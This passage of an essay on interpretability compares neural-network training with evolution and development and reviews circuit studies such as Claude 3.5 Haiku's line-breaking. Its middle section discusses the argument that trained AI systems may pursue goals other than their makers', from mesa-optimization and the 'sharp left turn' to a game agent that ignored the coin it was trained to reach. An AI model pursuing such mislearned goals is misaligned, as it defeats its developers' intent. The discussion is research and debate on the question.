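Reward training is the best case for the evolution view. Typically the model writes several answers to the same question, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Frank explains that "frequency" in the Price equation can mean any set of positive weights with a fixed total, including probabilities. If an update multiplied each answer's probability by its relative score, the covariance term would account for the whole change. Selection of this kind has the same form as Bayesian updating, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how well it predicted the data. Real reward training only approximates this multiplication, because all the answers depend on the same model weights, so making one more probable also changes the probabilities of others the model never wrote.

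Competing circuits are a less certain case of selection. A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out one step of a model's computation. Two circuits may do the same job in different ways, and training may strengthen one while the other fades. This resembles selection if a circuit's strength is treated as its number of copies, but a circuit that has doubled in strength has not left two descendants. Circuits can also share weights, so anyone who claims that training selects among them has to show that they can be told apart and counted.

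Another possible population is the set of candidate updates. Gradient descent usually works on a small batch of examples at a time, and each example suggests a slightly different change to the weights. Frank calls this a "quasi-population" method. He also treats the past weight settings used by Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, as a population spread over time. These descriptions are useful for comparing algorithms, but neither population meets Lewontin's conditions. Gradient descent averages the suggested changes, so none of them leaves more descendants than another, and Adam's past settings don't compete because each descends from the one before it.

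Even if one of these populations were real, training would still be a lifetime. When an animal has an infection, the immune cells whose antibodies bind the germ best multiply and mutate, and their descendants crowd out the other cells. This process involves variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, but it takes place inside one body over a few weeks, and biologists count it as part of how that animal came to resist the germ. In the same way, selection among one model's answers would be part of that model's development.

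Engineers sometimes train whole populations. In population-based training, which DeepMind published in 2017, many networks train side by side, and the weak ones periodically copy the weights of the strong ones. Covariance matrix adaptation, which Frank describes, generates variants of the current weights, ranks them by performance and shifts the weights towards the best. Evolutionary architecture search applies similar selection to whole network designs. An ordinary training run lacks the selection term that these methods have, so the lifetime view is the better default for it. Someone who wants to explain one conversation can still treat the conversation as the individual, as long as they say so and don't describe gradient descent as natural selection.

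The lifetime view also has a difficulty, because a company can start its next model from the trained weights of the last one, whereas a gull does not genetically pass on what it has learned. Frank distinguishes nonheritable learning, in which only the starting point passes to the next generation, from heritable learning, in which the result passes on as well. When learning is nonheritable, the ability to learn improves over the generations. A company that keeps a design but starts again from random weights passes on only a way of learning, while one that trains an old model further also passes on what that model learned. Training can therefore count as development and still affect later models.

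### The same step by selection and by gradient descent

So far the comparison has gone against the evolution view. But the mathematics of selection and of gradient descent really is similar, and this explains much of the view's appeal. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande gave the standard equation for selection on several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the list of changes in the population's average traits over one generation. β, the selection gradient, shows how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of the heritable variation in each trait, and of how far the traits vary together. Gradient descent has the equation

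Δw = −η∇L

in which w now stands for the network's weights and no longer for fitness, L is the loss, or error, and η is the learning rate. ∇L, the gradient, shows how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Both equations multiply a slope by something that sets how far to move. In Lande's equation that is the variation in the population, and in the simplest gradient descent it is one number for all the weights.

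In a network with only two weights, x and y, the loss might be L = ½(4x² + y²), which is lowest at (0, 0). The gradient is (4x, y), which is (4, 1) at the point (1, 1). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, gradient descent takes the step (−0.4, −0.1) from there. It moves four times as far in x as in y because the loss is four times as steep in that direction.

Now replace the network with a population of animals whose traits x and y average (1, 1), and let the logarithm of fitness be −L. The selection gradient is then about (−4, −1), the same slope with its sign reversed. If the traits vary independently, with variances of 0.01 in x and 0.1 in y, Lande's equation gives a step of about (−0.04, −0.1). If they also follow a bell curve, the exact step is (−0.038, −0.091). Although selection on x is four times as strong, the population moves more than twice as far in y because y has ten times the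 variance.

If the two variances had been equal and small, both methods would have moved in the same direction. If the traits had varied together, with a covariance of 0.02, Lande's equation would have given (−0.06, −0.18). The change in y nearly doubles under the same selection gradient because animals with a low x also tend to have a low y. Plain gradient descent has no such effect. Selection also tends to use up the variation it depends on, as Frank notes. The population may then have to wait for mutation to restore that variation, whereas an engineer can set η to whatever seems to work.

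### What the formal equivalences show

One family of training methods replaces the calculated gradient with trial and error. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, worked out when the two approaches are equivalent. Their procedure starts with one network and adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², to each weight. If the loss falls or stays the same, the procedure keeps the mutated network. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise returns to the old one. Here β sets how strict the test is and is unrelated to Lande's β.

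Very small mutations are about equally likely to lower the loss or raise it. The procedure accepts all those that lower it and rejects a few of those that raise it, more often when the rise is larger. This imbalance produces gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise that averages out over many independent runs from the same start. If the procedure never accepts a rise in loss, the average step still follows the gradient downhill, but its size no longer depends on how steep the gradient is.

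Whitelam and colleagues tested this on small networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. In one test, on a network with 7,489 weights and eight hidden layers, they averaged 100 runs of mutation and got almost exactly the network that gradient descent produced. In a less strict test, the paths of individual runs bore little resemblance to the gradient-descent path, although the average of 1,000 came close to it. The match breaks down as mutations get larger. Moderately large mutations can still produce a different kind of learning, but very large ones prevent learning. The result also does not extend to populations of networks that exchange information, or to mutations that change a network's layout.

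This result does not prove that gradient descent is evolution. Whitelam and colleagues stress that their procedure needs no population. At each step there are at most two networks, the current one and its mutant, and only one is kept. This is selection in a minimal sense, and gradient descent lacks even that, because it never creates a mutant to discard. A process with selection and one without it can thus lead to the same weights on average, and the weights alone would not reveal which process produced them.

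Frank's treatment is much more general. He writes a step of almost any learning process as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ stands for the traits or weights. The force f is the slope of performance. The metric M stretches or shrinks the step in each direction, b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. Lande's equation is the case in which M is the covariance of the traits. For plain gradient descent, M is η in every direction. Newton's method, an older technique for finding the best value of a function, takes M from the curvature of the performance surface, while Adam estimates a separate scale for each weight from the history of the run.

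Frank starts with a population and derives the term Mf from the covariance in the Price equation. He then lets the population shrink around its average until only one set of weights is left. The formula still holds because the size of the step depends only on M, f and the other terms, not on the number of individuals. His law therefore applies widely, but it cannot settle the choice between the two views, because it holds whether or not there is a population. Frank says that at this stage his law is "simply a notational partition of change" and that its value lies in the connections it reveals.

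### Human evolution as evidence about AI

The choice between comparing training to a lifetime and comparing it to evolution matters most in a dispute over whether advanced AI systems will pursue what their makers intend. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. If training is like evolution, training a system to achieve a goal may not produce a system that pursues that goal.

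Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave this argument its usual form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They pointed out that a network that searches for ways to reach a goal could score well in training even if its goal differed from the training objective. They used evolution and human beings as their example. Hubinger has illustrated one reason for the mismatch with a child who stubs a toe. A child who cared only about future descendants would have to work out how the injury affected them, which is much harder than responding to pain.

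Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described what he called the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point suddenly carry over to many new tasks while its good behaviour does not, much as human abilities outgrew the conditions in which human drives had served reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the broader argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Our ancestors' liking for sweet food led them to calories, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody could have predicted such preferences from the pressure that produced them, and that AI developers are in the same position.

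The critics reject the evolution view that this argument relies on. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), compares the genome to the code that programmers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. The genome's size relative to the brain's supports this comparison. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which would fit into 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution could not specify them one by one. It could only adjust a learning process and some inborn rewards and leave the rest to experience, whereas gradient descent adjusts an artificial network's connections directly.

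Quintin Pope uses this difference against Soares in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Most of what people learned used to die with them, because the genome could not carry it. Once culture could pass it on, abilities grew very quickly while genes hardly changed. Pope thinks that removing this bottleneck caused the jump, and that AI training has no such bottleneck to remove. He also explains modern tastes differently. People who love ice cream grew up with it, ate it and found it rewarding, rather than acquiring fixed goals on the savannah and misapplying them in a supermarket. The lesson for AI developers would be to avoid rewarding behaviour they do not want, which is more manageable than the lesson Soares draws.

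Defenders of the argument can answer part of this well. Gradient descent adjusts every weight, but only according to the network's outputs on the training examples. Two networks that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Training therefore sets behaviour directly only in the situations it covers. Hubinger and colleagues' version of the argument doesn't need a genome, because gradient descent plays the role of evolution in their example. Whitelam and colleagues' result also answers the possible objection that evolution is blind and gradient descent is not, since small blind mutations of a network's weights can lead, on average, to the same network as gradient descent. The important difference is whether the process changes the weights themselves or a recipe for something that will learn.

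Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the existence of badly behaved networks with a low loss doesn't make them likely. Countless networks also fit the training examples and fail on everything else, yet training usually finds ones that do reasonably well on new examples.

Experiments on networks bear on this more directly than human history does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Its training involved no genome and no second round of learning, so this kind of mismatch can arise without the features of evolution that Pope and Byrnes point to. But changing the training also reduced the mismatch, since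 the program ignored the coin much less often when it lay elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels.

The word "objective" also fits training better than it fits evolution. Fitness measures which variants left more copies. It changes with the environment, and no one specified it in advance for evolution to aim at. Kaj Sotala argued in a 2023 essay that it is misleading to call fitness the target of selection. Engineers, by contrast, choose a training loss in advance, and gradient descent works on it directly. It is therefore easier to say what a network was trained to do than what evolution "trained" people to do, though this doesn't settle what the network will do in a new situation.

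Even people who accept the evolution view can disagree about what follows from it. In their 2026 essay, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say that a language model's only goal, if it has one, is its training objective of reducing prediction error. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison with evolution to argue that a system's goals may be nothing like its objective. The human case supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Hardly anyone aims to have as many descendants as possible, so a process can strongly favour an outcome and still produce individuals who do not aim at it. But this is weak evidence of how often gradient descent will do the same, because it is a single case and evolution shaped brains only indirectly, through genes.

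Someone can reject the comparison with evolution and still worry about AI, as Byrnes does. He thinks AI systems that learn as brains do could well end up with dangerous goals, and he bases this on how rewards shape what a person comes to want within one lifetime.

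## Finding the mechanism that produces the behaviour

If training counts as a network's development, the question about mechanism is which parts of the trained network produce the behaviour and how they work together.

### What the search involves

A search for a mechanism usually has four steps:

1. Describe the behaviour and the conditions under which it appears.
2. Propose which internal parts produce it and what each contributes.
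3. Remove or change those parts, and do the same to other parts as a control.
4. Use the proposed mechanism to predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried yet.

Tinbergen's dummy eggshells showed what a gull responds to, but not which of its nerve cells produce the response. A researcher who has a network's weights can look for the parts that produce a given behaviour.

The resulting explanation has to name the parts, say what each one does, and show how their arrangement leads from the input to the behaviour. A list of parts that are active during the behaviour isn't enough, because some of them may contribute nothing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes, and be open to disproof. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*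 (2025), adds that good explanations compress what they explain. A printout of all the weights would fail this test, even though it would reproduce everything the model does.

### How Claude decides where to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a number for each token, which does not give the token's length. Models still learn to break lines in the right places. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The study first appeared online in October 2025.

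The researchers first tested the behaviour by replacing the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it was predicting the breaks with high probability. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last one has reached "also called", 42 characters in. The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so Haiku predicts a line break. When the passage describes tin instead, the next word fits and Haiku writes it. To get both cases right, the model needs the length of the current line, the permitted width and the length of the next word.

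Their first attempt to find the parts failed. They trained probes, which are simple formulas for reading a quantity off a model's internal activity, to look for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly. They made progress once they had a dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns of activity picked out by a program. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features strengthen or weaken one another on a particular prompt. Features for the position in the line and for the width of the previous line fed into features for the distance from the limit. These distance features and a feature for the coming word "aluminum" together activated a feature that favours a line break.

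### The curve and how the model compares counts

At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers for every token, which we can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the average point for tokens one character into a line, two characters in, and so on up to 150. The 150 points form a curve that looks much like a corkscrew from some angles, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among them. Ten features together cover the curve, each active along one stretch of it. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line, and another from about 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

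The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts far enough apart, and a separate dimension for each count, which would be wasteful. It is easy to miss because a probe that fits a straight line accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count. A probe can therefore read a quantity accurately without revealing how the model represents it.

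The model builds the curve with attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Five heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate of the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct it if those tokens are unusually long or short. Their outputs add up to a fairly accurate count, which heads in the next layer refine.

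Haiku represents the line width on a second curve. To detect that a line is nearly full, attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads rotate one curve against the other. A simplified version in two dimensions shows why this works. Place a count of i characters on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width of k characters at 2k degrees. An attention head measures how well two points match by multiplying their coordinates and adding the results, which on a circle of radius 1 gives the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first rotates the count by 16 degrees, the match is

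cos(2k − 2i − 16)

with the angle in degrees. This is highest when k − i = 8, so the head responds most strongly when eight characters remain, whether the line is 50 characters wide or 120. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply i by k, and the product would keep rising without a peak near the limit. The peak in this example is broad (with 30 characters left, the match is still 0.72), and the extra dimensions of the real curve allow finer distinctions.

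In Haiku, the representations of a character count and the matching line width are only weakly aligned before a boundary head acts, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards the cosine is close to 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern. One boundary head is not precise enough because its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines about three heads with different rotations. After finding the first, the researchers correctly predicted that there would have to be others.

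Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In tests on real text, such a boundary, using only three dimensions, ranked a true line-break position above another position about 91 per cent of the time.

### What the interventions showed

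To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues erased its dimensions in one early layer and compared the effect with erasing random dimensions. Erasing the curve seriously damaged the model's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. They also changed the model's count in the aluminum passage without changing the text, by replacing the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Altering those six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The same kind of substitution worked for the number of characters remaining.

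The most persuasive test used new inputs. The researchers looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text and found that some also attend to "@@". This string marks positions in git diffs (records of changes to code), where a count may need to start somewhere other than the last line break. That gave them a reason to test "@@" in prose, which they would not have had from only watching Haiku wrap lines. They inserted it into the aluminum passage while keeping the line the same length. The heads attended to it, and it disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mainly from code, had a large effect. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

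The explanation is still incomplete. For example, it doesn't cover how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words of more than one token.

Later work on another model suggests that a part can pass the removal test and still be a small piece of the mechanism. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Erasing it sharply increased the model's errors, while erasing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They also trained two improved versions of the model, which cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6 in one and 7.3 in the other. But when they copied the helix from either version into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. A good helix is evidently not enough, and the training must have improved something else as well.

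### "Just a next-token predictor"

The line-break study is relevant to the common dismissal of language models as "just next-token predictors". Scott Alexander discussed it in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A line break is a token, so deciding where to put one is next-token prediction, but Haiku does not do it by looking up how often a line break follows the previous token.

Alexander argues that dismissing an AI as just a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with how it works. Evolution shaped people too, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. He compares AI companies to evolution, so his closer comparison for next-token prediction is predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly by predicting the teacher's next word, but still adds by carrying the one.

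Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a similar argument in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. If a simple objective meant a simple system, they say, humans would be "just next-child producers". They add that people wrote the training text for their own purposes, so a model that captured those purposes might predict the text better. Most current models also go through post-training, they note, although pretraining still takes the vast majority of the data and computing power. They don't claim to have shown that language models think, and they aren't responding to critics who name a specific missing ability, such as a grasp of meaning as opposed to form.

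"Next-token predictor" accurately describes a model's output and its pretraining, which is part of its development, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. The line-break study shows that the mechanism need not be a table of word frequencies. It doesn't show that Haiku understands anything, since a short conventional program can also wrap text.

The best reply to Alexander is that the objective still constrains which mechanisms form. A model is unlikely to learn to count characters unless counting helps it predict its training text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) gives this some support. GPT-2-XL predicted 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, while Pythia-410m, a much smaller model, predicted 63.8 per cent. T-Tech suggests that the training data explains the difference, but did not test this by varying the data. Llama's errors were also larger on long lines,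 and Todd and colleagues think this may be because such lines are rare in training text. Researchers have also predicted some kinds of failure from the training objective. And a language model emits one token at a time, so its computations can affect the text only by changing the probabilities of tokens.

These points are right, but they don't justify the word "just". A model that emits one token at a time can still compute things about later tokens. In the aluminum passage, the next token is a line break, and Haiku has already represented the word that will come after it. The objective favours any mechanism that gets line breaks right, which helps to explain why Haiku has one. But nobody could have predicted from the objective that the mechanism would rotate curves or that "@@" would disrupt it.

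### What a circuit diagram leaves open

The opposite mistake is to treat a circuit diagram as an explanation of what the behaviour is for. Gurnee and colleagues call some features "boundary detecting" and others "break suppressors". These names sound like statements of purpose, but they only describe what the features contribute to the computation. The function of line breaking depends on facts outside the diagram, such as whether users preferred models that did it well, and the circuit would look the same whether or not they did. Most people read a chatbot's answers in a window that wraps the text automatically, so the behaviour may have made no difference to them.

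The researchers also show that, in a simple physical model, a rippling curve is the best way to pack many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. This shows that the curve suits Haiku's task, but not how training produced it or why Anthropic kept a model that has it.

A mechanism may also serve tasks other than the one that led researchers to it. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a circuit in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that estimates how far the model is from a target length. The circuit has the same geometric pattern as one that researchers had found in another company's model. It helps the model write a sentence of exactly twelve words, end a DNA sequence in the right place and format a table, so naming it after any one of these tasks would misrepresent its scope.

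### The comparison with animal physiology

Interpretability researchers can erase six dimensions in a model, restore them and try others, whereas a physiologist who damages part of an animal's brain usually cannot repair it and try another part. The researchers can also read every weight exactly and run the same input as often as they like. If the model's owner allows it, they can give identical copies to other laboratories. Claude's weights are private, which is one reason outside groups repeated the line-break work on open models.

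Researchers can have exact access to a model's weights without knowing exactly how the model produces a behaviour. The features in an attribution graph come from a second network trained to approximate the model, and the approximation is incomplete. Replacing internal activity can also put a model into a state that no real input would produce, and Todd and colleagues cite work showing that such replacements can give illusory results.

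Physiologists and interpretability researchers also face the problem that several mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. Haiku has sets of boundary heads at more than one layer, so removing one set might change little if another can compensate. A removal that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the part was unused. Mechanisms may also differ between models. Haiku already has an accurate count after its first two layers, whereas T-Tech's probes read the position best at layer 5 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 18 in Gemma-3-4B. These probes show where the information is easiest to read, but not how each model uses it.

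T-Tech also reports that the helix turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, but this means little because the statistical method it used leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary, and flipping one axis reverses the turn. Models trained differently can show the same behaviour, so a mechanism found in one model is only a hypothesis about another.

### Whether behaviour should come first

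In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile to answer the questions that matter most, such as when to trust a model. They mainly criticise the search for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. One probe trained to tell true statements from false ones failed when the statements contained negations. Later probes did better, but even a successful probe might be detecting what experts commonly believe instead of what is true.

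Current probes also can't easily distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. People accept different things depending on the stakes, so a researcher would have to vary the stakes and observe what the model does. Other philosophers have considered "perfect internal access" to language models an advantage. Friedman and Duede reply that such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient, at least for desires.

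Two examples come from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues. The first is that nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would discover flight. The second concerns weakly electric fish. Experiments on them had mostly used electrical signals that covered the whole body. When researchers watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much more local signals. They then tried local signals in the laboratory and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

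Friedman and Duede would therefore vary the prompts, the tools available to a model and the length of the conversation, using tests that a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. They cite a study in which models' stated opinions and choices shifted as the models read and debated more. Such shifts matter to anyone relying on a model in a long conversation, whatever mechanism produces them. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work is worth pursuing, but doubt that it provides even the largest part of the explanation.

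*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the division between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading", because behavioural evidence helps researchers propose mechanisms. The line-break study began with behaviour and returned to it to test the explanation. But behaviour alone doesn't settle which mechanism produced it. For example, a model whose stated opinion shifts during a debate may have revised something like a belief, or it may be imitating the most recent text. A developer who wants to prevent the shift needs to know which.

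The discovery of the "@@" effect partly supports Friedman and Duede, though, because the researchers found it by examining the heads in a wider range of text than the wrapped prose they had started with. Friedman and Duede's advice seems right about where to begin, but it would be a mistake to wait for a complete account of the behaviour before looking inside. Researchers found the filtering mechanism in electric fish by both studying the behaviour and looking inside the animal. The objection is strongest for states such as belief or intent. An experimenter can count the characters in a line and check a probe against that count, but there is no agreed way to check whether a model believes what it writes.

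## Finding out how training produced the mechanism

A complete account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku compares its two curves would not explain how training produced those curves. That is a question about development, which researchers study by following a network through training and interfering with it along the way.

### Stories about finished models

Naomi Saphra argued for studying how training produces a mechanism in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. By "creationism" she means explaining a trained model from its final state alone. She says people who see a trait without knowing its history tend to make up a cause, as in the fable of how the leopard got his spots.

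Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. European naturalists first took the markings for camouflage. Charles Swynnerton suggested that a prinia uses them to tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Later evidence supports him. The parasites' favourite hosts lay eggs with more individual markings than other birds' eggs have, and a host species that spread to an island without parasites gradually lost its markings. Camouflage was a reasonable guess, and Tinbergen's tests supported it for gulls' eggs, but the naturalists had not tested it on the prinia's.

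A structure in a trained network might likewise be a by-product with no function, or it might be vestigial, meaning that it is left over from an earlier stage and the present behaviour no longer needs it. Removing the structure doesn't always show whether the network uses it. For example, a network may stop relying on attention heads that formed early, while other parts learn to cancel the heads' output. If a researcher removes the heads, the other parts still try to cancel the missing output, and performance falls, making the heads seem necessary. The opposite error is also possible, because a part that the finished network doesn't need may have been essential to its development.

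Saphra thinks some claims can be made without a training history. For instance, the finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property of the input. She also says that causal claims need experiments, however closely someone has watched the training. She draws her comparisons from evolution, but on the view that training is like an organism's lifetime, the history she asks for is the network's development.

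### Checkpoints, dates, interventions and repeats

The procedure starts with saving checkpoints and running the same test on each. Saphra's co-authors had found that copies of a text classifier, differing only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), fell into clusters that generalised differently. The clusters might have been two stages of one path, with some runs slower than others. Checkpoints showed that models deep inside a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on. Some runs were therefore stuck rather than slow, although others moved to the better cluster.

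The series should include the untrained network, because some interpretability methods find plausible patterns even before training. *Position*, a June 2026 paper by Biderman and colleagues, cites such results for sparse autoencoders, which pick out features, and for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. If a method finds the same pattern in the untrained network, the pattern is not evidence of what training did.

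Few outsiders can study how training produced a mechanism in the largest models. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints and even more rarely a second training run. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small open models.

The next step is to date the onset of the behaviour and of the suspected mechanism. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, use a simple rule. If f(t) is a score at training step t, and Δ is a fixed number of steps, the onset is the t that maximises

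[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The onset is the step t at which the gain just after t most exceeds the gain just before it. Suppose a grammar score, measured every 5,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 35,000, is 50, 51, 52, 62, 70 and 72 per cent. At step 20,000, the next gain is 10 points and the last was 1. The difference of 9 is larger than at any other step, so the onset is step 20,000, give or take the 5,000 steps between checkpoints.

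An onset can also look sudden because of how answers are scored. If an answer has five tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3 to 59 per cent, so a researcher who counts only fully correct answers will see a jump. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that their jumps remained under continuous measures.

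Knowing when a mechanism formed can rule it out as the original cause of a behaviour that appeared earlier, but can't show that it caused a behaviour that appeared later, because some third change may have led to both. Removing the mechanism at every checkpoint helps narrow this down. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes doing this with his colleague Rivière to find out how small language models tell the "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from the one in "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two attention heads began to link "lamb" to the adjective at about the time the model began to separate the two meanings. Disabling such heads made no difference at early checkpoints, when the model could not yet do the task, but hurt performance at later ones. Performance fell less in larger models, which had several heads with similar roles.

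Removal tests don't show whether the network had to develop the mechanism. To test this, researchers change when the mechanism forms and check whether the timing of the behaviour changes too. Usually they add a penalty to the training objective that discourages the mechanism from forming, and switch the penalty on or off at chosen steps. They can also change the data; Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which the syntactic complexity of the training text determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. Such experiments show that the intervention affected the result, but a penalty rarely changes only one thing, so the suspected mechanism may not be the cause.

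Finally, the researcher repeats all this with other seeds, because a single run cannot show whether a result comes from the training method or from that run's starting weights. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across many runs, they are probably linked. If they don't, there may be no link, or the runs may have been too similar to reveal it.

### Neurons that respond to one kind of picture

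Networks trained to classify pictures often contain neurons that respond strongly to one category, such as Labradors, and weakly to everything else. *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos of Facebook AI, asks whether this selectivity helps the network classify pictures or is only a by-product. People naturally suppose that it helps, because neuroscientists have learned a great deal about the brain from what single cells respond to, and a neuron that responds to a category people can name is easy to understand.

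Earlier researchers had switched off selective neurons in finished networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, intervened during training instead. They scored each neuron's selectivity as

SI = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average response to its favourite category and b its average response to the others. (They also add a tiny number to the bottom line to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single category scores 1. They added the network's average score to the training objective as a penalty, so that gradient descent reduced selectivity along with classification errors. They trained 20 networks at each strength of the penalty.

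| Network and pictures | Reduction in selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | By a factor of 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | By a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the penalised networks had spread the same preferences over combinations of neurons, but the most selective combinations they could find were less selective too. Image classifiers can evidently do without much of their selectivity, so it is puzzling that training produces it.

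Both men then worked on a study that looked for the answer in early training, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023). The team trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, for 90 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four blocks of layers. In the first three blocks it fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last block, next to the output.

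They then switched off the most selective neurons at different points in training. In the first and third blocks, this did more damage early in training than later, whereas switching off random neurons did about the same damage throughout. But even in the early epochs, switching off random neurons in these blocks did more damage than switching off selective ones.

In their main experiment, Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalized selectivity in the first three blocks. Networks that had the penalty from the start learned less well for as long as it stayed on. Networks whose penalty began after one or five epochs did almost as well as those with no penalty. The researchers suspect that selective neurons are a crude shortcut. Early and late layers represent pictures in similar ways at first, so late layers may be able to use an early layer's preference for Labradors directly.

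"Vestigial" fits these neurons because they mattered more earlier in training, and some remain although the trained network can do without them. The navel is a comparable leftover in a human lifetime. But the fit is imperfect. When the penalty ended after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20, so the early burst of selectivity helped but was not essential. In two smaller versions of the network, the first two blocks showed no early burst, yet their selectivity settled at about the same level as in ResNet-50. Their final selectivity can hardly be left over from a burst, which casts some doubt on whether the final selectivity in ResNet-50 is left over from one.

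Later accounts simplify the experimental results. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improves when researchers prevent selective neurons from developing, and Biderman and colleagues write that such neurons damaged performance. But performance improved in only one of the three networks. In ResNet-50, a mild penalty on selectivity from the start of training made little difference to performance, and a strong one reduced it.

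### Changing when a grammatical structure forms

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When "builds" is hidden in "the bird builds nests", one head attends to "bird", the subject, and another to "nests", the object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they wanted to know whether BERT needs it to learn grammar.

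A comparison of 25 finished BERT models suggested that the structure didn't help with grammar, since models with more of it were no better at grammar. But when the team followed three runs through training, they saw the structure form abruptly about 20,000 steps in. Soon afterwards, the models' scores jumped on a grammar test in which they have to give an acceptable sentence a higher probability than an unacceptable one.

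To change the timing, Chen and colleagues penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

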